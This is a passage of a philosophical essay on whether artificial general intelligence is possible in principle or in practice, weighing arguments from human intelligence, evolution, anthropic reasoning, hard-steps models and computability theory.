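That leaves people who think something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for this strong form of it. He still says the matter isn't entirely settled. If these dualists are right, humans are not wholly physical systems, and the human example may not even show that AGI is possible in principle.

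Chalmers's other version relies on evolution:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to get the same result much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers responds by changing "produced" to "produced mechanically and nonmiraculously" in both premises, which makes it easier to accept that people could do what evolution did. But someone who thinks human intelligence was a fluke will now deny that evolution produced it "nonmiraculously", so the argument still depends on how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case.

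In both versions, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on research or a general loss of interest could all do this. Chalmers limits what counts as a defeater, because the claim that AI will arrive unless something prevents it would be nearly empty. He admits that shortages are a borderline case. If emulating a brain took more electricity than the world could ever generate, one could say either that people had the capacity but were in unfavourable circumstances, or that they never had it. Either way, people could not build AGI on computers.

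In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half, though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He acknowledged that every route to AI had proved harder than expected.

### Whether a simulation has to be perfect

Some critics think the human example proves much less than this. They argue that a thing's existence doesn't show that it could have come about in any other way, so human intelligence doesn't even prove that someone could grow a working brain in a vat. They think it proves even less about computers, since a computer can't perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, which is far simpler than a brain.

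They are right that people can't always make what nature has made. Mammoths once existed, but it doesn't follow that a geneticist could produce one. Still, where a thing came from doesn't determine what it can do. A jeweller can't make a new heirloom, because a ring becomes an heirloom through its history. But the ability to prove theorems depends on what a system is like now, so an exact copy of a mathematician could prove them on its first day. The point about origins is therefore a reason to doubt that people can build AGI, but not that AGI is possible in principle.

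No computer that stores a finite number of digits can accurately simulate a real double pendulum for long. A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. After a hard push it swings chaotically, which means that tiny differences in how it starts soon become large ones. Suppose, with invented figures again, that any error in the angle grows tenfold every second. A computer that has the starting angle right to a billionth of a degree will be off by a whole degree after nine seconds. Recording eleven more decimal places would add only eleven seconds.

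The natural reply is that a simulation can work without being perfect, as weather forecasts and flight simulators do. People don't usually assume that a simulation will fail until somebody proves that it won't, so anyone who thinks the brain is an exception should give a specific reason. For example, intelligence might depend on chaotic activity that disappears when a computer rounds off the activity of neurons. That may be true, but the behavior of a pendulum isn't evidence for it.

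The pendulum better supports the other side. Two real double pendulums from the same workshop, released from as close to the same angle as possible, will also move differently within seconds, yet both are still double pendulums. Brains are unpredictable in detail too, since a synapse, the junction between two neurons, often fails to pass on a signal. If someone could rerun a woman's day with one molecule out of place, she might say different things at lunch, but she would be no less intelligent.

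A simulation only has to get right what stays the same across such differences. For the pendulum, this includes how often the lower arm swings over the top, and for a person, it includes being able to follow an argument or plan a holiday. That is why Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. AGI also doesn't have to emulate anybody, just as calculators multiply correctly without imitating how people do it.

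So reproducing intelligence requires the same function as the brain, but not a perfect copy of it. This doesn't settle how rough a simulation can be before it loses that function. A weather model with too coarse a grid may produce no hurricanes, and a brain emulation that left out too much might not think at all.

Critics also argue that the fear of what would happen after AGI depends on software differing from brains, whereas the human example depends on their being alike. Hardly anyone worries that a clever man with good notes and the right drugs will keep making himself cleverer until he takes over the universe. People do worry about software doing this, partly because rewriting software is much easier than rearranging neurons. Both could be true, since software and brains can be alike in some ways and different in others. But human beings are an example only of human-level intelligence,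 so anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs other evidence for it.

### Simulating and duplicating

A critic could accept all this about approximate simulations and still say that they are meant to help people understand a thing, not to take its place. The philosopher John Searle made a well-known argument of this kind in 1980. A simulated storm leaves everybody dry and a simulated fire burns nothing down, so he saw no reason to think a computer simulating understanding would understand anything. He held that duplicating a mind requires reproducing the brain's causal powers, and that running the right program isn't enough.

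Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rulebook tells him which symbols to write in response, and by following it he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't either, because it does nothing that the man isn't doing.

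A simulated storm is a poor comparison for many cognitive tasks. A real storm produces water, which a computer can't do by calculating. But a simulated pocket calculator gives the right sum, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one, because sums and chess moves are information.

Searle's argument therefore doesn't touch AGI if performance defines it. In his own story the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants the performance and denies the understanding. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside for this reason. For the purposes of his argument he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, and he notes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that understands what it is doing needs an answer to Searle. Someone who uses it to mean a machine that could do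 her job does not. (A lack of understanding might make some task impossible in practice, but then the machine would fail at that task and would fall short of AGI on grounds of performance.)

### How far likeness carries

Philosophers ask more generally how anyone can know that something is possible when it has never happened. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, answers that people often learn this from what has happened to similar things. A woman knows that her wooden table could break because other wooden tables have broken, and that she could survive a six-hour cardiac arrest because somebody else has.

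The reasoning has three steps. Another table was wooden and later broke, so it was possible for that table to break. From this she generalises that wooden tables can break. Her own table is wooden, so it can break too. In symbols, with φ for the shared feature, ψ for the outcome and ◇ for "it is possible that", the generalisation is

for every *x*, if φ(*x*) then ◇ψ(*x*)

and the whole inference is only as good as the choice of φ. When the shared feature really does support the conclusion, Roca-Royes calls it an "epistemic anchor".

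Many shared features are not anchors. A few animals are naturally purple, and cows are animals, but this doesn't show that a cow could be naturally purple. The purple animals are only distantly related to cows, and no mammal has natural purple pigment. It would be different if the cow had a purple sister. It would also be different if about 80 per cent of furry mammal species had purple members, even if no cow had ever been purple.

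It is hard to know which features are anchors. Prelević argues in *Modal Empiricism and Knowledge of De Re Possibilities* that Roca-Royes's account can hardly be stated in a form that isn't redundant. One related worry is that a woman who already understood why wood breaks could work out that her table might break without having heard of any other table. People who don't yet understand what makes something intelligent are in a worse position, because they have to guess which similarities matter.

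Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical about what people can know to be possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that he agrees people know everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have been two feet to the left of where it is, but denies that they know remote ones, such as that a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron could be transparent. Someone who pictures a scientist at a Nobel ceremony holding up something that looks like glass hasn't imagined transparent iron, because nothing in the picture makes the object iron. Van Inwagen thinks that imagining transparent iron would take about as much structural detail as a physicist would need when trying to explain superconductivity. Visser (2019) reports him as saying that philosophers who believe they can conceive of it "are fooling themselves".

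Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's argument rests on a doubtful theory that people learn something is possible by imagining an entire possible world that contains it. Dohrn (2019), in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, warns that the same demand for detail also threatens everyday knowledge. But van Inwagen is surely right that a vivid picture can be very weak evidence that something is possible. A film about a thinking computer is much like the Nobel ceremony, because the audience hears an actor's voice from a speaker and learns nothing about whether a computer could think.

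#### Three candidates for AGI

Suppose biologists grew a human brain in a vat. It would share its cells and genes with ordinary brains, and its wiring too if all went well, and these are probably the features that matter most. But ordinary brains also have bodies and spend years among other people, and nobody should expect much from a brain that has had neither. If the biologists could supply a substitute for both, the human example would make it very likely that the brain could think. Even van Inwagen's demand for detail would be fairly easy to meet, since biologists know a good deal about how embryos grow brains. An argument from likeness is at its strongest here, but it does nothing to show that AGI can be built on computers, because the brain in the vat would not be software.

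A brain emulation would share none of the brain's materials, only its organisation, which is the pattern in which neurons connect and affect one another. The question is whether that organisation is enough for intelligence. Cochlear implants are some evidence that it is. Deaf people who have them can learn to understand speech, although an electronic device does the job of the cells that normally turn sound into nerve signals. However, those cells only feed signals to the brain, and nobody has replaced a person's frontal lobe with a chip.

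Van Inwagen's demand for detail is harder to meet for emulation. Someone who claims to imagine an emulation should be able to say which properties of a neuron the computer must copy, and how to measure them in some 86 billion neurons. Picturing a face on a screen that talks like one's grandmother isn't enough. Chalmers argues instead from the general principle that simulations can get as close as one likes to any physical process, and the case for emulation depends more on this principle than on what we can picture.

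A large language model, which is a neural network trained mainly to predict text, is much less like a brain. Both contain many simple units whose connections change with experience, but so do mouse brains and networks that only read handwritten postcodes, so this similarity is not a reason to expect general intelligence. Language models also produce sentences very like people's. That may be good evidence about language models, but it comes from testing them, not from the existence of humans.

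Human beings would exist whether or not language models led to AGI. For someone who already accepts that AGI can be built on computers and is asking only whether present methods will get there, human intelligence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence either way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, both believe that human-level machines are possible. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that both said at Davos in January that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis described the systems of the time as "nowhere near" AGI, though that remark may be out of date because companies have released much stronger models since.

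Roca-Royes adds that people can sometimes get better evidence about what is possible by making something. A breeder who produced a purple calf would show that cows can be purple. Similarly, if engineers emulated a small animal's brain and the emulation behaved like the animal, they would have a reason to think that organisation is an anchor.

### Whether human beings are general

The argument from the human example assumes that humans have general intelligence, which some people reject. In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that "there is no such thing as general intelligence," as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He objected to people using the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general. His example was chess, which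 he thinks people play very badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a better example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines cutting them in an infant and inserting a device that shuffles the signals, always in the same way. Every signal still reaches the brain, so no information is lost. But the visual part of the brain has mostly local connections, and signals from neighbouring points in the image no longer arrive next to one another. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. If he is right, people see well only because their brains come prepared for images of a certain kind.

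Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of thing it is learning. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. But he described brains as "extremely general" and argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that human brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines.

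The appeal to Turing machines is the weak part of this reply. A home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine, since it could run any program given enough memory and time, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Being able to run a program is also very different from being able to learn what the program does. Rao complained about this confusion.

Hassabis was more persuasive about chess. He conceded, in effect, that a computer can beat Magnus Carlsen because Carlsen has limited memory and limited time to choose a move. But he was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are good evidence that human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them, but not that they extend to everything.

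François Chollet, an AI researcher, had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2019, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Chollet used "generality" for the ability to handle the full range of tasks within human experience, and "universality" for the ability to handle any task anyone could practically tackle in our universe. He thought humans had generality but not universality. In one experiment he cites, people were much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than the shortest. On the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point.

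Yampolskiy uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Software can work out a password from the sound of someone typing it, or estimate a person's age from a picture of her retina. If, as he believes, no unaided human could learn to do such things efficiently, then humans are not general. He concludes that true AGI would be superintelligence, and that a human-level machine would fall well short of it. He imagines a company unveiling a human-level machine that fails to multiply 317 by 913, and explaining that most people can't do that either.

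#### What the denial changes

None of this harms the argument if AGI means human-level breadth. In that case one can take the words "general intelligence" out of the premises altogether:

1. Human beings can perform nearly the whole range of cognitive tasks that human beings perform.
2. Human beings are physical systems.
3. The same parts in the same arrangement will do the same things, whoever arranged them.
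4. Therefore an artificial system that performs nearly the whole range of human cognitive tasks is possible in principle.

The new first premise is hard to deny. Retinal images and shuffled optic nerves don't bear on it, because it makes no claim about tasks that humans can't do. According to The Decoder, LeCun's collaborators object that a definition limited to human abilities cannot be general. That is a reasonable objection to the word "general", but it doesn't affect whether such a machine could exist.

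LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term "AGI" and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", but according to Columbia Engineering he also believes that human-level intelligence in machines is possible. His denial that people are general is therefore mostly an objection to the term. Rao, however, needs the same denial to defend his comparison of AGI with a time machine. That comparison applies only to a machine that could do anything at all, not to one that could do what an ordinary person can.

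The new premise needs care because no individual performs nearly all human tasks. Very few people can do research in quantum physics, as Yampolskiy notes, and most of those who can would be poor simultaneous interpreters. One person is an example of a system that can do most everyday cognitive tasks and learn some difficult ones, but not of a system that matches the best expert in every field, which some definitions of AGI require.

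Humanity as a whole comes closer, and it is a physical system too. If an artificial copy of one person is possible in principle, so are copies of a physicist, an interpreter and ten thousand other specialists, who together would cover almost everything people do. So expert-level AGI is possible in principle if a large group of minds can count as one system. But the resources needed for emulation would grow in proportion to the number of experts, and the human example is no evidence that anyone could build one mind with all their abilities using fewer resources.

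If AGI has to be universal, humans are not an example of it, and LeCun and Yampolskiy are right that the word "general" hides this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun wrote with three colleagues, proposes replacing AGI with a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, and can also fill the gaps where humans have no skill. This goal is much more ambitious than human-level AGI, and humans are also not a precedent for either part of it.

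## What evolution shows about difficulty

Like Chalmers, the roboticist Hans Moravec expects engineers to repeat what evolution did, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote him as writing that nature's examples should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

Evolution adds to the human example by showing that general intelligence can come about without anyone having a theory of it, since nobody designed human beings. That is a good answer to people who say nobody could build a mind before understanding one. But "in short order" is a claim about difficulty, and something can be possible and still be enormously hard, just as someone who shuffles a pack of cards into perfect order shouldn't expect to do it again.

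Shulman and Bostrom break the inference from evolution to engineers into three steps:

- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not very hard for evolution.
- If it was not very hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Most of their paper is about the inference that, because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it was not very hard. They argue that our own existence can't justify this inference.

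### Why every observer finds a success

A reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from them. Everyone she interviews would have a winning ticket whether one ticket in ten won or one in a billion.

People who study the history of life are in much the same position, because they must come from a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can be made only where observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence arises on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Even then, every civilisation that evolved would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

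Suppose the universe has a trillion planets suitable for life. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence arises on 1 in 10 of them, or 100 billion planets. On the hard hypothesis, it arises on 1 in a billion, or about 1,000 planets. In both cases, someone almost certainly exists to observe that intelligence evolved on her planet.

If there were only a thousand suitable planets, the chance that anyone existed would be about one in a million under the hard hypothesis, and our existence would be strong evidence against it. But the observable universe has far more than a trillion stars, so the case with more planets is more realistic.

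### Two ways of counting observers

How much we can learn about the two hypotheses from our existence depends on a disputed question in probability. On the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), an observer should think of herself as someone picked at random from her reference class, which is the group she counts herself among, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), observers should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

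Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. Before a woman sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely under SSA, but tails is 100 times as likely under SIA because it creates 100 times as many people. She then learns that her number is between 1 and 10, which would be true of everyone after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails under SSA and equally likely under SIA, and neither assumption has given obviously silly answers.

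In the planet example, SSA makes our existence useless as evidence. Whichever hypothesis is true, all evolved intelligent beings live on planets where intelligence evolved, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Someone who started at 50 per cent for the easy hypothesis should stay there.

SIA favours the easy hypothesis by the ratio of the numbers of observers. If civilisations are about equally populous, that is

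100,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 100,000,000

and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 99.999999 per cent. Even if she had started at a million to one against the easy hypothesis, she would end up at 100 to 1 in favour of it.

Strictly, SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. If intelligence evolved very quickly, most civilisations would arise on planets younger than ours, and some might have colonised Earth before humans appeared. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think SIA allows intelligence to be orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not absurdly rare.

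It is suspicious that SIA would let someone learn so much about biology without any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that if other evidence made the 1-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, someone who uses SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that SIA would also make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes".

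Philosophers haven't settled which assumption is right. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent for the easy hypothesis, gives each assumption an even chance of being correct and averages their answers. Her credence rises to about 75 per cent, the same increase that ordinary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would produce. This gives the easy hypothesis some support, but far too little to justify Moravec's great confidence.

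### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Evolutionary history can still be evidence under SSA. Observers were certain to find that whatever their existence required had happened at least once among their ancestors, but not that it had happened twice or in other animals. People don't need echolocation in order to exist, for example, so finding it in bats is informative. If someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation is found on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, then learning that bats have it should make her think 100 per cent is 100 times as likely as 1 per cent.

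Evolution probably didn't reach memory, learning and tool use by a fluke, because it did so several times from a simple starting point. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

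Slides by Shulman on the website of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) leave three explanations open:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor.
- Getting to octopuses and crows is easy, but getting from there to humans is hard.
- The ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend, and only planets with that piece of luck have observers.

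A trait that evolved many times can still depend on one lucky event in a common ancestor. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If opsins were a fluke, the number of times eyes evolved would make vision seem easier to evolve than it is. Animals can also have a kind of cleverness that evolution could not have developed into human intelligence, just as nobody could turn a chess program into AGI by improving its chess.

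The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence may be poor evidence that the last stretch of evolution towards that level is hard. People have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche that a rival would need. If the first clever toolmakers usually prevent others from arising, most civilisations will find no rival species, whether that stretch is easy or hard.

### Carter's hard steps

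In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion, so people appeared after roughly 80 per cent of the available time had passed. Carter found this odd because the time brains take to evolve seems to have nothing to do with how long stars last.

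Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long, the match between the biological and astronomical timescales is a coincidence. If it takes much longer, intelligence never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it tends to evolve late. He thought the last possibility was the most likely.

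In his model, a step is hard if intelligence requires it and its average waiting time is longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. So among planets that succeed before their time *T* runs out,

share that have succeeded by time *t* = (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*

and the average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1). Carter first assumed that the Earth would have about ten billion years, half of them still to come, and inferred only one or two hard steps. With 5.5 billion years in total and about one billion left, *n* comes out between four and five. He revised his own estimate upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

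By the same formula, about 21 per cent of successful planets would succeed as early as the Earth did if there were seven hard steps, but only about 2 in 10 billion would if there were a hundred. Evolution therefore probably didn't need hundreds of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

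But that one step could be arbitrarily hard. The economist Robin Hanson explains this with a burglar who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Suppose there are two locks, one that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years. The burglar almost always fails. When he does open both within the hour, each takes about 20 minutes on average, so the times from his successful attempts wouldn't show which lock was harder. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to describe how cancers appear, and they sometimes use it to infer how many rare mutations a cancer needs.

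Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. For each step, they gave equal starting probability to each power of ten in the waiting time, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. In a model with only two steps, the origin of life and the origin of intelligence, they began with a 42 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligent life in time. After they took the dates into account, this fell to less than 3 per cent. If steps happen at random and at a constant rate, the dates are evidence that intelligent life does not evolve easily. The estimate of how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, which the researchers admit is arbitrary.

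#### The case against hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They think people came late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the planet's history.

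They also doubt that an event must have been improbable if it seems to have happened only once. Plants get their energy from chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from different bacteria only about 100 million years ago. Three such species are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would know that the event had happened twice. A first success can also prevent a second, by filling the niche or changing the environment.

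| | Carter's hard steps | Mills and colleagues' alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Why people came late | Lucky planets usually succeed late | Suitable conditions came late |
| Why some steps seem unique | They were improbable | Other cases died out, or the first prevented them |
| Oxygen-rich air on older Earth-like planets | Rare if a hard step comes before it | Common |
| Signs of technology on old enough Earth-like planets | Rare | Common |

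Astronomers may eventually test these predictions with telescopes. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to Carter's model but have not falsified it.

Their alternative replaces the biological coincidence with a geological one, that oxygen took about as long to build up as the Sun takes to make the Earth uninhabitable. This is less puzzling, because it is not surprising that a planet's air and rocks change over billions of years, whereas Carter had no idea how long brains should take to evolve, so his starting guess covered many orders of magnitude. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen. Faster rates became more probable, but rates that give intelligent life less than a one-in-a-trillion chance still had more than 60 per cent of the probability.

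#### Which steps engineers have to repeat

Even if Carter is right, most of the hard steps may not matter for AGI. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Programmers don't need to reproduce photosynthesis, for example, because computers run on electricity. If the origin of life was very unlikely, civilisations are rare in the universe, but that doesn't make intelligent software harder to write.

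The candidate hard steps that concern minds do matter. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so both have to appear together and then remain stable. If they are right about language, there is a hard step between apes and people. But that step was starting a language where none existed, and engineers can give a machine the languages people already have.

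### What it would cost to run evolution again

A more direct way to use evolution to reach AGI would be to simulate it on a computer and wait for intelligence to appear. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They assumed the simulation could skip everything before nervous systems and only had to reproduce the activity of neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10²⁵.

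A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, for each second of activity. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. So it needs

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

operations per second. More detailed neuron models raise the figure and cruder ones lower it. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, though the crudest model they mention works out at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they calculated that a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Computers have since become faster by a few powers of ten, not by fifteen.

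Producing intelligence could take much less computation than evolution did. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as contests between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence alone and set a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the project's feasibility depends on the answer.

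Rerunning evolution could also take more computing than this. The estimate leaves out bodies and surroundings, and simulating a realistic world might take more computing than simulating the brains in it. The estimate also assumes that evolution would succeed again. If only one planet in a billion gets from the first nervous systems to human-level intelligence, an engineer should expect to need about a billion reruns, which raises the range to 10⁴⁰–10⁵³.

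The usual reply, correctly, is that engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search. They can study working brains, test a design without waiting for it to breed, and abandon approaches that reach a dead end. The resources needed to rerun evolution are therefore no reason to think AGI infeasible. However, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, optimism about engineers has to rest on evidence about engineers. Someone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity could expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, so she doesn't need the argument from evolution.

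Evolution firmly supports only the claim that AGI is possible in principle. It doesn't show that AGI can be built on computers, because rerunning evolution would take more resources than anyone can obtain, unless the process could be made far more efficient. The best evidence that building AGI is not too hard comes from the octopus and the crow, and it covers only the range of intelligence between a worm and a crow.

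## What theory can rule in or out

Theorists have sometimes settled whether something can be built before people finished trying to build it. Engineers don't need to test each new design for a perpetual motion machine, because any such machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program will ever stop. A similar proof about AGI would be much stronger than the evidence from octopuses and crows.

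Several people think theory can settle whether AGI is possible, but they disagree about the answer. The physicist David Deutsch argues that the laws of physics make it possible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that it is mathematically impossible. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, allow that a computer could have a human-like mind in principle, but claim to have proved that nobody can produce one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

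### What a universal computer can simulate

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Turing proposed, in effect, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules, as in long division, given unlimited paper and patience. This is called the Church-Turing thesis. Nobody has shown that brains work by following fixed rules, so the thesis doesn't prove that a computer can do whatever a brain does, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

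In 1985 Deutsch proposed a physical version, which people now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, whether or not the system follows a procedure. Turing's own machine can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. Ordinary computers can still approximate a quantum system as closely as one likes, but the general methods for doing so quickly become hopeless. (To describe 300 particles with two states each, a computer may have to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.)

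The argument for AGI is that a brain is a finite physical system, so a universal computer can simulate it, and the simulation will do what the brain does. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch concluded that AGI must be possible in principle, because some program can imitate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. But he was just as sure that the methods of the day wouldn't produce it. He wrote that researchers had made no progress towards AGI in six decades because they had no theory of how minds create new explanations.

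Deutsch says in the essay that he proved the principle, whereas Landgrebe and Smith call it a conjecture about physics. Both descriptions are fair, because Deutsch derived the principle from quantum theory, but nobody can prove that quantum theory is the whole truth about nature, and physicists have no accepted theory that combines it with gravity. Penrose expects the missing theory to include processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and if he is right, the principle is false. Nobody has found such a process, in brains or anywhere else, so the principle seems likely to be true. It is the best theoretical answer to Penrose, but it does not refute him.

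The principle also sets no time limit, so a simulation that needs a trillion years to work out one second of thought would satisfy it. It therefore doesn't answer Kelly's objection about limited time and memory. The physical argument makes it very likely that AGI is possible in principle, but it is almost no evidence that people can build it on computers.

### Networks that can represent anything

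People who argue that neural networks could be intelligent often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. According to the theorem, a neural network with a single layer of units between its inputs and outputs can match any continuous function (one whose output never jumps when the input changes very slightly) as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs, if it has enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, some network should approximate it.

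The theorem guarantees that the right network exists, but gives no way of finding it. Training starts with more or less random connections and adjusts them to reduce the errors on a set of examples. The resulting network can easily do well on those examples and badly on others. The theorem also doesn't limit the network to a practical size. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, so having this property does not show that a system will become intelligent.

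Landgrebe and Smith make this point about training, and add that the theorem covers only fixed functions with bounded inputs, while people live in an open world that keeps changing. This second argument is less convincing. A person's inputs are bounded, because her eyes and ears can send her brain only so much in a lifetime. She may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday because other things have happened to her in between, but we can count her whole history as part of the input. (If her answers are partly random, the network can approximate their probabilities instead.) The resulting function would be extremely complicated and therefore harder to learn, but the theorem would still apply.

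### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first argued from conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, claimed that there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue, that there can therefore be no program that masters it, and that nothing counts as an AGI unless it can hold a conversation. In a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), they extended the argument to intelligence in general. It goes roughly like this:

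- Human intelligence is the product of a complex system.
- Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
- Computers can only run mathematical models.
- Therefore no computer can have human-level intelligence.

They use "complex" to mean something more specific than "complicated". The parts of a complex system depend on one another, and the system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium, evolves, and behaves differently in different contexts. They contrast such systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Almost everything in nature is complex in this sense, including organisms and the weather.

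Their formal argument concerns a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. In an idealised bottle of water at perfect rest, one molecule will eventually spend equal time in every part of the bottle, so an observer could learn as much from following it as from a snapshot of all the molecules.

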